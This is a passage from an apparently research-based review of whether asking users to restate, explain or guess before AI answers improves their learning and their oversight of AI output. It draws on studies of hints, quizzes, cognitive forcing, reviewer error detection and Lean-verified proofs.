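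However, the experiment measured whether people remembered their own texts, not whether they understood nuclear power. With the ordinary chatbot, much of the wording came from the chatbot, which is probably why people remembered it less well. Recall also improved with the two designs that only hid the response, the 15-second display (about 0.67 on average) and the four-key one (about 0.61). Both made copying difficult, and one participant who used the timed version said, "I just wrote it myself." Elenchus may also have improved recall largely by making copying difficult, and less through its questions.

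All six kinds of friction took longer on average than writing without AI. For a text of 50 to 80 words, people needed a little over three minutes with the ordinary chatbot, about four and a half minutes alone, and about six minutes with Elenchus. They also found Elenchus more work than writing alone and remembered slightly less with it. Elenchus could still be worthwhile if it improved the quality of their arguments, but Chen and Gero didn't assess this. User Echo was less demanding than writing alone, though it took longer.

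Some participants also met the software's requirements without doing the thinking they were meant to encourage. One design required users to write prompts of at least 20 words and limited replies to about half the length of the prompt. One person padded prompts with strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in text that the chatbot had written earlier.

Users can try the same trick on an explanation gate by asking the assistant to explain its code and pasting the explanation into the box, where it should score well. Sankaranarayanan describes several measures to stop participants from adding code without passing the gate, but none to stop them from passing it with Claude's words. Participants in a paid experiment may not have thought of this or may have considered it cheating. People who used the gate every day at work would probably discover the trick within a week.

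### Extra time, feedback and small groups

None of the four papers compares explaining an answer with spending the same amount of time on it in another way. Participants with the gate spent 16 more minutes on their apps than those without it. Students who predicted and explained spent 13 more minutes on a topic than those who only received the code. The extra time could account for much of any benefit, as it may in the older research on self-explanation.

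Participants who explained answers also got extra teaching. GPT-4o's guiding questions pointed them towards what they had missed, Eleftheriou and colleagues' chatbot corrected misunderstandings, and Kazemitabaar and colleagues showed students the right answer after three failures. An assistant could provide much of this without asking for explanations, for instance by adding a short note on the most common mistake. To find out whether explaining itself matters, researchers would need to compare a group that explains with one that reads such notes for the same amount of time, and perhaps with another that explains but gets no reply.

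The groups were also too small to reliably detect a realistic effect. Self-explanation has an average benefit of 0.35 standard deviations over reading a ready-made explanation. If restating an assistant's answer helps as much, an experiment would need about 130 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Three of these experiments had 26, about 21, and ten or eleven people per group. In the other two, every participant tried every condition, with 42 people in one experiment and 24 in the other.

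Experiments this small tend to overestimate any reliable effect they find. Sankaranarayanan found a 38-point difference, or about 0.9 standard deviations, which is more than twice what the earlier research would predict. Part of the excess may be luck, and part may come from the close match between the gate's question and the bug. A gate would probably help less with an ordinary mixture of bugs, but it might still help enough to be worth using with beginners.

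Finally, all four papers tested people on the same day, usually within an hour or two. This could bias the results in either direction. The gate's benefit may fade once participants forget the code they explained. But retrieval practice did worse than rereading at first and better only later. If explaining works similarly, a test at the end of the session could miss most of its benefit.

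## Do other ways of keeping users thinking work better?

An assistant can make users think without asking them to restate anything. It can give hints instead of answers, ask for a guess before it explains, have users take notes, quiz them later, or tell them how much of the work they are handing over. Some of these methods have been tested in much larger trials than restating has. But most of the trials compare one method with free use of a chatbot, so a method can look better just because it avoids the harm that free use does.

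### Hints instead of answers

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports a trial with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each session, students practised maths that their teachers had already covered, using their notes and textbook, and then took an exam without any help. During practice, some students could also use a plain GPT-4 chatbot. Others had a guarded version, which the researchers had instructed to give hints instead of solutions, with advice from teachers. The table compares both AI groups with the remaining students, who had no AI.

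| | Practice problems | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Guarded tutor | 127% better | No reliable difference |

Students with the guarded tutor did more than twice as well in practice as students without AI, but no better on the exam. A school that looked only at practice scores would have thought both tutors were a great success. Hints prevented the damage, but there is no sign they taught students anything extra.

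Students often asked the plain chatbot for solutions and copied them, and didn't notice that they were learning less. Students using the guarded tutor were more likely to ask for help with a step or try their own answer. Withholding solutions probably caused much of this difference, but the guarded tutor also included teachers' advice, and the trial can't separate the two effects.

People can learn more with help from an AI system than with no help at all. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people. Those who got help written by ChatGPT on maths problems had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got none. The Turkish students without AI still had their notes and textbook, which may be why hints added so little.

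Hints may need to be paired with practice. Philip Oreopoulos and colleagues tested this with more than 6,000 middle school students in Tennessee, according to FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor*. The students practised fractions for 50 minutes on software that either showed a worked solution after a mistake or had an AI tutor go through the mistake with them. After a mistake, half of each group also had to solve three problems of the same kind in a row before moving on.

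A week later, students who had both the AI tutor and the three-in-a-row rule scored about three percentage points higher than those with the conventional software. Adding the tutor without the rule did not produce this gain, which came mainly on the easiest questions, those most like the ones students had practised. The rule resembles an explanation gate, except that students get through it by solving problems instead of describing them. It has a similar weakness, since students can guess their way through.

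Maier and colleagues cite evidence that withholding answers can also discourage weaker learners and make them rely on the system more, and that people get around the restrictions if an unrestricted assistant is available. An explanation gate has the same problems, but a hint at least moves the user towards the answer. Someone stuck on a fraction problem gets further with "find a common denominator" than with a request to explain a solution they couldn't have produced. This may be why guided hints reliably helped with Eleftheriou and colleagues' coin puzzle and restating did not.

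### Guessing before reading

An assistant can also ask a question before it explains something, when the user doesn't yet know the answer. Psychologists call this a prequestion. *Using ChatGPT-Generated Prequestions to Improve Memory and Text Comprehension* reports four experiments by Pan, Schweppe and colleagues with adults recruited online who knew little about vehicle brakes. In the first, 45 people tried to answer two questions written by ChatGPT, such as what distinguishes hydraulic from mechanical brakes. They then read a 675-word text about brakes and looked for the answers. Another 45 just read the text.

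Hardly anyone guessed correctly, but on a test about five minutes after reading, people who had guessed outscored those who only read by 1.12 standard deviations on the same questions and 0.78 on new ones. The result on new questions is more useful, because people who have already seen a question know what to look for. It means the average person who guessed did better than about 78% of those who only read.

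Those who guessed also spent longer on the text, about seven minutes compared with under six. Pan and colleagues controlled for this in the third experiment by giving everyone six minutes to read. Before reading, everyone spent 160 seconds on either two prequestions or a ChatGPT-written outline of the text. The prequestion group still scored higher by about one standard deviation or more. In the fourth experiment, with a shorter outline and a newer model, the prequestion group scored higher again, but by as little as 0.34 standard deviations on some questions.

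These results are encouraging for assistants because the method takes under three minutes and doesn't require users to know anything or assistants to have a carefully designed prompt. In the third experiment, people who got questions from a one-line prompt did at least as well on unfamiliar questions as people who got questions from a detailed prompt. But everyone took the test within minutes, so the experiments don't show whether the advantage lasts a week. The instruction to find the answers may also have led people who had guessed to expect a test.

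Pan and colleagues cite research in which questions that drew on several parts of a text worked better than questions about a single detail. In another experiment, questions that required inferences worked less well than questions the text answered directly, possibly because people couldn't find the answers. So before an explanation, an assistant should ask something that the explanation will plainly answer. This is nearly the opposite of the advice for restatement requests, which come after the explanation and should ask about something it left open.

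Participants in Pan and colleagues' study had to find the answer in the text themselves. Chen and Gero's User Echo instead gave people a fuller text to adopt, and it didn't reliably improve recall. An assistant that asks for a guess and immediately corrects it may lose much of the benefit of guessing, so it would probably do better to give its normal explanation and let the user work out where the guess went wrong.

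Asking students to attempt a problem first may also make later feedback less likely to harm their learning. In *When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning?*, Eason Chen followed 148 students in a discrete mathematics course who could use both a chatbot and a tool that commented on proofs they had already written. Students who used the chatbot more did worse on exams, even after Chen adjusted for their earlier performance and confidence. Students who used the proof tool more did not do worse. But students chose which tools to use, and those who were struggling may have turned to the chatbot more often.

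### Taking notes

Note-taking is the closest of these methods to restating an answer that is still on the screen. Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues tested it in *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory* with 14- and 15-year-olds at seven schools in England, and analysed the results of 344 of them. Students spent 10 to 15 minutes on each of two short history texts, one about apartheid and one about the Cuban Missile Crisis. Everyone studied one text with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. For the other text, one group took notes without the chatbot and the other group took notes and used the chatbot. Three days later, the students took a surprise test.

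| | Facts (out of 20) | Comprehension (out of 12) | Free recall (out of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1: chatbot | 8.8 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Group 1: notes | 10.8 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Group 2: chatbot | 9.0 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Group 2: chatbot and notes | 9.7 | 4.1 | 4.2 |

Students who only took notes scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher on facts and comprehension than students who only used the chatbot. Adding notes to the chatbot raised scores by only about 0.13 and didn't improve free recall. Students with both tools had to divide the same few minutes between them, and asked the chatbot roughly six questions instead of nine. Notes may help partly because students have to read closely enough to decide what to write, which they have less reason to do when a chatbot will summarise the text.

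This result counts against asking users to restate answers if they respond by adapting the assistant's words. However, Kreijkes and colleagues had no group that only read the texts, so the result could mean that notes help, that the chatbot distracts, or both. The chatbot was also several generations behind current ones, and a better one might have explained more.

Students' opinions of the methods didn't match their test results. In the group that tried each separately, 42% preferred the chatbot and 27% preferred notes, and on average students rated the chatbot as more helpful for learning the text. Similarly, Contractor and Reyes found that undergraduates who had studied without AI overestimated its benefit. These students guessed that using it would have raised their scores a week later by 25.5 percentage points, when the actual gain was 3.9. Those who had been allowed to use AI guessed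 3.0. Users who choose their own way of learning won't necessarily pick well, though those who have tried learning with AI may judge it more realistically.

### Quizzes over several weeks

All the methods so far take place on the day the user asks the question. Research on retrieval practice suggests that an assistant should also return to an answer later, which it could do if it remembers past conversations. Akgun and Toker (2026) tried this in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* with 89 undergraduates learning multiple regression, a method for predicting one quantity from several others.

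Every student first answered questions from an AI agent, which asked for more detail when a reply was superficial. They then studied the normal course materials. Over the next seven weeks, each student had three practice sessions with the agent. One group got feedback and questions that adapted to their earlier answers. A second group got a fixed list of questions without feedback. The third could ask the agent whatever they liked.

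At the end of the semester, average scores were 78% with adaptive quizzes, 75% with fixed quizzes and 67% with free study. Only the gap between adaptive quizzes and free study was statistically reliable, and it was large, at 0.92 standard deviations. The fixed quizzes may well have helped too, since their advantage of 0.57 standard deviations over free study narrowly missed the threshold for statistical reliability. Nothing shows that adapting the questions made the quizzes more effective, so an assistant could start with simple fixed quizzes.

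Students who took quizzes also put in more effort. Raters who read the conversations scored these students' engagement at 0.85 and 0.74 out of 1, compared with 0.49 for free study. In free study, a student with no particular question can easily get through a session without thinking about regression.

The test's 14 multiple-choice questions may have measured students' knowledge poorly, however. Students took one version before the seven weeks and another afterwards, and their first scores didn't predict their second. Scores on two tests of the same topic should be more closely related than that. Such noise usually hides differences between groups instead of creating them, but it is another reason not to rely on the exact size of the gap. The experiment also can't show whether answering questions before the lesson helped, because everyone did so.

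### Telling users how much help they are taking

Hints and quizzes both prescribe what users should do. Maier and colleagues instead let users decide and tried to make their decision better informed. In August 2026, 704 adults in the UK practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without AI. Most practised with an assistant that gave guidance by default and the full answer if they explicitly asked for it.

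Some participants also saw a short message after each problem. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding on the next problem. A chart showed how much of the work the assistant had done, on a scale from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The message never told them to ask for less help. Other participants could earn points based on how much they did themselves: ten for a correct answer with no help or only guidance, five after asking for an intermediate result, and one after asking for the full answer. Another group got both the messages and the points.

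| | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Score on the final test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant with messages | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant with points | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant with both | 10% | 64% |

The messages roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a full answer. They seem to have worked mainly by breaking a habit. After asking for one answer, people who saw the messages asked for the next one too 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people who didn't see them.

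The effect on the test is less certain. The two groups that saw the messages scored, on average, about five or six points higher than the two assistant groups that didn't. Maier and colleagues had predicted an improvement and tested only for that, which gave a *p*-value of 0.03. A test that also allowed for harm would have given 0.06. The groups that saw the messages also scored close to people who never had AI, so here too the method may only have offset the loss from using the assistant.

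Points had no reliable effect on test scores or on requests for full answers. They did make people use the assistant less overall, but that isn't necessarily an improvement, because someone who avoids all help to protect a score also misses guidance that might have taught them something.

The assistant's default of giving guidance first and the answer on request may matter as much as the messages. Fewer than 40% of the people who had the assistant alone ever asked for a full answer, and their test scores were not reliably lower than those of people without AI. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment with fractions, most people had mainly asked for answers. The two experiments differ in other ways, but this default adds very little friction, and users who only want the answer can still get it.

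Messages like these suit a series of similar exercises better than everyday use. A person who asks about a visa, a recipe and a spreadsheet formula has no single skill for the assistant to report on. The messages also didn't make people better at predicting their scores or at telling which of their answers were right. An assistant still has to ask users about a topic to show them that they have misunderstood it.

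### What steering usually achieves

Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers steered a random group of learners towards a particular way of using an AI tool and compared them with learners who used the same tool freely. In four of them, the steering raised later test scores. The largest gain, 0.78 standard deviations, came from a fixed sequence of prompts tested by Hou and colleagues. The other gains were much smaller: 0.22 for written guidance tested by Gallegos, 0.18 for a guarded tutor tested by Bastani and colleagues, and 0.13 to 0.14 for adding notes, tested by Kreijkes and colleagues.

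The other two studies found no benefit. Bassner and colleagues gave students a tutor that supported them step by step, and they learned about as much as students with ordinary ChatGPT. Franco and colleagues gave students written guidance, after which they pasted fewer questions into the chatbot but did no better on the exam. Franco's result is a reason not to judge any method, including restatement requests, by whether it changes how people behave.

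Apart from the one large result, steering raised scores by 0 to about 0.2 standard deviations. The estimates for restating are much higher, but they come from small experiments, and larger trials would probably produce estimates closer to that range.

ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode are public versions of the guarded tutor. According to Maier and colleagues, all three use guiding questions and support the learner's own reasoning. At launch, ChatGPT's Study Mode was also instructed to ask users for restatements.

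The result from Turkey doesn't readily apply to a study mode that people choose. Bastani and colleagues assigned students to the guarded tutor and had them use it in class. At home, a student who gets a guiding question can switch back to the ordinary chatbot and get the solution. People who choose a study mode would probably have asked for explanations anyway. A fair test would offer the mode to some students and not to others, then compare everyone in the two groups, including those who were offered it but never turned it on.

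### Explaining or practising

A restatement takes time that the user could have spent on another problem. Chen compared these two uses of time in an experiment with 92 adults who knew algebra but not advanced calculus. Everyone practised calculus for 60 minutes. One group only solved problems, another also picked explanations from a menu, and the third had to write explanations. An AI system scored the written explanations and corrected them after two poor attempts in a row.

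People who wrote explanations got through about 17 problems, compared with 59 for those who only solved problems. Both groups improved by roughly nine percentage points overall, but the writers did 11.9 points better on questions about whether a problem contained enough information to solve it. Picking explanations from a menu made no reliable difference, which fits the weak results for that kind of prompt in earlier research.

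People who spent the hour doing much less practice and a lot of explaining did no worse on ordinary problems, and were apparently better at noticing when a method can't be used. But their advantage was clearest when they had to explain their judgement, and they had just spent an hour practising explanation. When people only had to choose an option, the advantage shrank to 9.3 points and could have been due to chance. The explainers were also working through their own reasoning about problems, which is more than someone does when restating an assistant's finished answer.

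### Matching the method to the user

When a user wants to understand something new, such as a report or a medical condition, the best-supported method is to ask a question before explaining it. This is quick, and it worked for people who knew almost nothing about the topic. If the user also needs to remember the material a month later, the assistant should add a few short quizzes over the following weeks. Restating can serve as one of these quizzes if the assistant hides its answer first.

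Students get better at a kind of problem by solving problems of that kind. An assistant can leave that work to the student by giving hints and making the full answer available on request. A few more problems after each mistake add some of the practice that hints alone don't provide. Messages about requests for help make sense for students who keep asking for complete answers. Asking students to restate an answer adds little here unless they know the steps but not when to use them.

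The evidence for explaining is strongest when users must judge whether a method or piece of code suits their situation. The programmers in Sankaranarayanan's study had to find out why an app failed, and the participants in Chen's had to notice that a problem couldn't be solved. The user with the screening question is in a similar position, because the next test they read about will have different numbers.

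Prior knowledge changes what an assistant should ask. A complete beginner can learn from guessing at a question about brakes, because the answer comes a few minutes later. But they can't usefully spend twenty minutes on hints for a calculation they have never seen, and if asked to explain a solution, they are likely to repeat its words. A worked example followed by a similar problem is a better start for them. Hints and explanations suit people who know enough to take the next step. Experts gain little from any of these methods on routine questions, and asking them to explain what they already know only delays them.

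The evidence for these distinctions is weaker than for the methods because few of the trials compared beginners with experts. Maier and colleagues found no sign that their messages worked better for more confident people or for those who enjoy thinking hard, but neither trait is the same as knowledge. Chen proposes an assistant that simply acknowledges a strong explanation, gives a hint for a partial one, and corrects the user only after repeated failures, but hasn't tested it yet.

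An assistant usually doesn't know how much a user knows, and asking a question before answering is a quick way to find out. For example, it could ask the user to guess what percentage of positive screening results are correct. A user who says 90% needs the explanation and perhaps a follow-up question, but one who asks how common the disease is has already shown the understanding that a restatement request is meant to check.

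## Does understanding an answer help people oversee AI?

Someone can understand an answer and still not notice that it is wrong. So whether asking people to restate answers improves oversight depends on what they lack when they check an AI's work and how much of it they have time to check.

### What an overseer needs

To catch a mistake, a person may need skill in the field, knowledge of the particular output, and a sense of when to doubt it. For a manager checking AI-written code that charges customers, skill means knowing how payment systems go wrong, for instance that a customer who clicks twice may pay twice. Knowledge of the output means knowing what this code does after a double click. A sense of when to doubt leads the manager to consider double clicks even when the code looks tidy and has passed its tests.

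Restating an answer mainly helps people learn what the AI produced. For example, a manager who has to explain what the AI's code does after a double click must first find out. Writing a few sentences is far too little practice to build skill. Getting stuck might make the manager doubt the code somewhat, but a manager who can restate it fluently gets no warning if something is wrong with it.

The experiment by Oertel and colleagues, in which people looked for planted errors in short programs, gives some idea of how much skill and knowledge of the code each help. People took about 52% less time per error in code they had produced with a chatbot than in code they had never seen, and another 22% less in code they had written alone. Each extra point on a five-point scale of programming proficiency went with 37% less time per error, although people rated their own proficiency. About 13% of the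 errors people marked in unfamiliar code were false alarms, compared with 2% to 3% in code they had written or prompted.

But these results probably overstate how much knowing an output helps, because participants could remember the working version of their code. The error is usually already in the first version an overseer sees, so they have no correct version to remember.

Many participants also didn't know when to doubt the AI. Ten said they had checked the AI-written code only superficially, and one described this as "tests pass, zap, done". Screen recordings showed no obvious increase in checking when people used AI, even though it had saved them time.

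### Automation and the skill to supervise it

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in factories and cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave people to supervise the machine and take over when it fails. This takes away the practice people need to do either job well.

An experienced operator can bring an industrial process to a new operating level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of watching a machine make those adjustments, the experienced operator may be a beginner again. Operators usually have to step in when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need to be better than average when they are out of practice.

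People also find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use. Bainbridge thought that operators who learned about a process only in a classroom wouldn't understand much of it or remember it. The first automated plants ran well partly because their supervisors had once controlled them by hand, which the next generation wouldn't have done. Something similar could happen with programmers, since those who used AI in Shen and Tamkin's experiment fell behind those who didn't, most of all on finding errors.

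Operators also need to know what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge noted that some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the plant. A restatement request could do something similar, because it makes people build a picture of an output before they have to act on it.

However, Bainbridge also described the old method of making operators write down readings in a log to keep them attentive. It didn't work reliably, because people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Similarly, a user can swap a few synonyms into an assistant's answer without taking in what it says.

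Companies often install a machine because it makes better decisions than the operator. If it does, the operator can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The operator could follow the machine's reasoning only if it used methods and worked at a speed that a person could follow, even if this wasn't the most efficient way. Likewise, asking users to restate an answer doesn't help if they could never have understood it.

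Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short part of each shift or, failing that, having them practise on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, since they otherwise get so little practice. The equivalent for AI users would be to do some of the work without the assistant, and restating its answers is a much weaker substitute.

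### Making people think before they accept

Many experiments have used cognitive forcing functions to improve people's sense of when to doubt. These interrupt a quick decision to make people think, as checklists do for doctors and pilots. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing designs with AI advice. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times out of four, and otherwise overlooked it and suggested replacing another.

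Some participants immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation. In the forcing designs, others had to decide for themselves first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

| | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient, AI wrong | Followed the AI, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| AI with an explanation | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| AI with forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

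Forcing made people much better at catching the AI's mistakes, but they would still have done far better without AI on the questions it got wrong. Forcing also didn't raise their overall score. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that people with forcing did about five percentage points worse when the AI was right. They seem to have become more suspicious of the AI's advice in general, without getting much better at telling good advice from bad.

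The three designs didn't differ reliably. If a 30-second wait really works about as well as deciding first, much of the benefit may come from the pause. The same could be true of an explanation gate. None of the designs asked people to restate anything.

Buçinca and colleagues worried that forcing mostly helps people who enjoy thinking hard. When the AI was wrong, these people chose both the right ingredient to replace and its best replacement 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. The figures for everyone else were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient alone, so the evidence is mixed.

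Later results have been mixed too. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce how much AI recommendations influenced judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. It also cites five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. People can check a filled-in maze at a glance, but an explanation of a patient's risk gives them little to verify. Restating probably has the same limit, because it can show users what an answer claims, but they still need some way to test the claim.

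*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study of 77 people whose assistant gave them some plausible misinformation. People who relied less on the assistant first made sure they understood the task, while those who relied on it more skipped this step and copied whole paragraphs. Some accepted false information even after hesitating over it. The researchers only observed these habits, so careful people may be more likely both to understand the task and to rely less on the assistant. But the groups differed in how well they understood the task, which asking users to restate the answer doesn't check.

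### What people and AI reviewers miss

People miss most errors in some kinds of AI-written work. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

AI reviewers can do much better on other material. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics and machine learning papers. The strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, while two weaker systems caught less than 5% of even the obvious ones. Litvak didn't count false alarms, and nobody gave these papers to human reviewers for comparison. Still, running a second and third AI reviewer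 may catch more errors than asking the user to restate the answer.

Litvak's systems missed seven errors, all omissions that Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports a similar weakness in AI systems that check clinical notes, and five kinds of fix didn't solve it. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' study didn't catch errors often, but they caught omissions about as often as other errors, which suggests that people could add to AI checks by looking for what is missing. For example, a patient may know they take another medicine that the assistant's advice doesn't mention. A faithful restatement would leave out the same information, so to learn about it, the assistant would have to ask the user what its answer leaves out.

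An AI reviewer can also make people less watchful. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two mistakes people make with automated aids, following incorrect advice and overlooking problems the aid didn't flag. A user who sees that three AI reviewers have approved an answer has even less reason to look for the missing medicine.

### When the answer is wrong

The strongest objection to asking users to restate answers is that it could make them believe wrong ones. In 1991, the psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed experiments in which people explained or imagined how something might be true, and they usually became more confident that it was. In an experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues (1977), people read a patient's case history and explained why the patient might later have done something, such as joining the Peace Corps. They then thought it more likely that the patient had done it, even if they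 knew the event was hypothetical. Koehler suggested that people have to treat a claim as true for a while to explain it, and that other possibilities then come to mind less easily.

Writing for an audience can also change what people believe. In a 1978 experiment by Tory Higgins and William Rholes, students read about a man whose behaviour could seem good or bad. They then wrote a description of him for someone they thought either liked or disliked him, and slanted it towards that person's view. Later, their memories and opinions of the man had shifted in the same direction. This didn't happen to students who expected to write a description but never did.

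A restatement request combines the two situations, because the user explains to the assistant why the answer it just gave is true. A gate also rewards the user for agreeing.

If the assistant's answer is wrong, its feedback on the user's restatement may make things worse. The assistant will probably judge the restatement against its own answer, so it will accept one that repeats the mistake and correct a user who has got it right. If the assistant must accept the restatement before the user can continue, the user who was right may not be able to.

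The danger may have limits. Later experiments by Gerald Echterhoff and colleagues found that people's memories shifted much less when they slanted a description to earn a reward than when they wanted to share the other person's view. Users who resent having to restate an answer and write whatever will let them continue may therefore be fairly safe, while those who trust the assistant are more at risk. The early experiments also used claims that people couldn't check, about an ambiguous stranger or an unknown future. Explaining a wrong answer about a calculation or a program may instead expose a contradiction, as it did for the boy in Chi and colleagues' experiment who changed his mind about where blood goes.

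Research on the illusion of explanatory depth found that trying to explain something lowers people's confidence that they understand it. This doesn't resolve the objection, because Koehler's review is about people's confidence that a claim is true. A user could easily finish restating an answer, realize they don't fully understand it, and still think it must be right.

The experiments on restatement requests don't settle whether restating a wrong answer makes people more likely to believe it. Kazemitabaar and colleagues, for example, gave every student correct code. Until someone tests this, an assistant should assume that restating makes an answer somewhat more convincing, whether or not it is correct. An assistant that is unsure of its answer therefore has a good reason not to ask for a plain restatement.

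### Asking for the weakest step

An assistant could ask users which step of an answer is most likely to be wrong instead of asking what the answer means. Suppose the assistant in the screening example had wrongly claimed that a positive result is 91% likely to be correct because the test gives a false alarm to only 9% of healthy people. A user might accurately restate this as, "The test is rarely wrong about healthy people, so a positive result can usually be trusted," without noticing the mistake.

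A user asked to find the weakest step might write, "It starts with 9% of healthy people and ends with 9% of positive results. Are those the same people?" They aren't, and this is where the answer goes wrong. Asking for the weakest step means the user doesn't have to defend the answer, and it fits a remedy Koehler discusses, in which people explain how the opposite could be true.

It is harder for the user, though. Someone who knows nothing about screening may pick a step at random or start to doubt a correct answer. An assistant could help by suggesting two or three assumptions and asking which one the answer depends on most.

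*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach with 214 people. Each participant reviewed an AI system's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group answered multiple-choice questions, each with one false option, about what each step of the plan assumed. Another considered what would happen if a key step changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

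The people who looked at assumptions accepted reliably fewer faulty drafts than the people who considered changes. The people who did neither exercise fell in between and did not differ reliably from either group. Participants nevertheless rated the questions about changes as more helpful.

A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict this, because the people who looked at assumptions gave the least accurate feedback. But the order of all four groups is exactly reversed, as is the difference between tasks with and without errors. The simplest explanation is that the analysis predicted the odds of a mistake, but the paper reports them as the odds of a correct answer. If so, looking at assumptions roughly halved the odds of a mistake compared with doing neither exercise.

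Dropout is another reason for caution. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the four groups in turn, so the groups should have started about equal in size. But 60 people finished in the group that did neither exercise, and only 45 finished in the group that answered questions about assumptions. About a quarter of the assumptions group must have left, and those who stayed may have been more careful than those who left.

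The follow-up question about a 10% disease rate in the screening example can still be useful despite the poor result for questions about changes, because it tests whether the user has understood a correct explanation. A question about a change is a poor way to look for errors, since the user has to assume the rest of the answer is correct. The assistant should therefore ask one when it is checking the user's understanding, but not when it wants the user to check its work.

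### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose people catch 20% of the errors in outputs they don't understand and 60% of the errors in outputs they do. If they understand a share *u* of the outputs, they catch

0.2(1 − *u*) + 0.6*u* = 0.2 + 0.4*u*

of the errors in what they review. Now suppose that restatement requests raise *u* from 20% to 60% but make each review take 34% longer, which is how much Sankaranarayanan's gate added to building time. In the time it used to take to review 100 outputs, people can now review about 75.

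| | Without requests | With requests |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that people understand | 20% | 60% |
| Errors caught in reviewed outputs | 28% | 44% |
| Outputs reviewed in the same time | 100 | 75 |
| Errors caught across all 100 outputs | 28% | 33% |

Requests to restate answers raise error detection by 16 percentage points in the outputs people review, but by only five points across all outputs, because reviews take longer and a quarter of the outputs now get none. If the requests made each review more than 57% longer, people would catch more errors without them.

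The result depends a lot on how much understanding helps. If understanding raised the catch rate only from 20% to 30%, the requests would cut overall detection from 22% to 19%. With the catch rates from Oertel and colleagues' experiment, 67% in unfamiliar code and 80% in code people had produced with AI, overall detection would fall from about 70% to 56%. Understanding may well matter more in programs longer than theirs, but a request that takes this much time has to improve detection a lot to be worthwhile.

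The order in which people review outputs may matter more than requests for restatements. Suppose ten of the 100 outputs contain an error, and eight of those are among 25 outputs that people can recognise as risky. If people review the risky outputs first, they catch about 41% of the errors even at the slower pace. If the assistant asks for restatements only on the risky outputs, they catch about 40% and leave eight or nine outputs unreviewed instead of 25.

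People who have time to review everything can instead weigh the time the requests take against the harm a missed error would cause. If one output in ten is wrong, and a two-minute request improves detection by 16 percentage points, people spend about 125 minutes on requests for each extra error they catch. If one output in a hundred is wrong, they spend about 21 hours. So as AI systems become more accurate, restatement requests become less worthwhile, unless the errors that remain are much more serious.

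*Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to an AI reviewer of financial statements. Each lookup takes three minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, so a full check of nine lookups saves time only if more than 4.5% of the drafts contain an error. The reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. The experiment had no human reviewers, but if people's reviews follow the same pattern, a quick look at many outputs may catch more errors than a careful look at a few, which would be another reason to avoid long requests.

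### Proofs that nobody has to understand

In mathematics, people can now be sure that a result is correct without understanding why. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. In 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze had small doubts about one of his own proofs and challenged others to check it this way. A team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

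AI systems now produce mathematical proofs in bulk. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI later withdrew three of the papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. At a week per paper, a mathematician would need about 14 years to read them all, while a computer can check the Lean code without anyone reading the proofs.

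But people still have to know what the computer has checked. According to a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes from the Xena post, about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code had code that didn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed that it did.

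This is a promising use for a restatement request. The user only needs to say what the theorem in the code states and whether it is the one announced in the paper, without following a hundred pages of proof. The same applies to software that passes its tests. The manager in the payment example could learn more by saying what the tests cover than by reading the code line by line.

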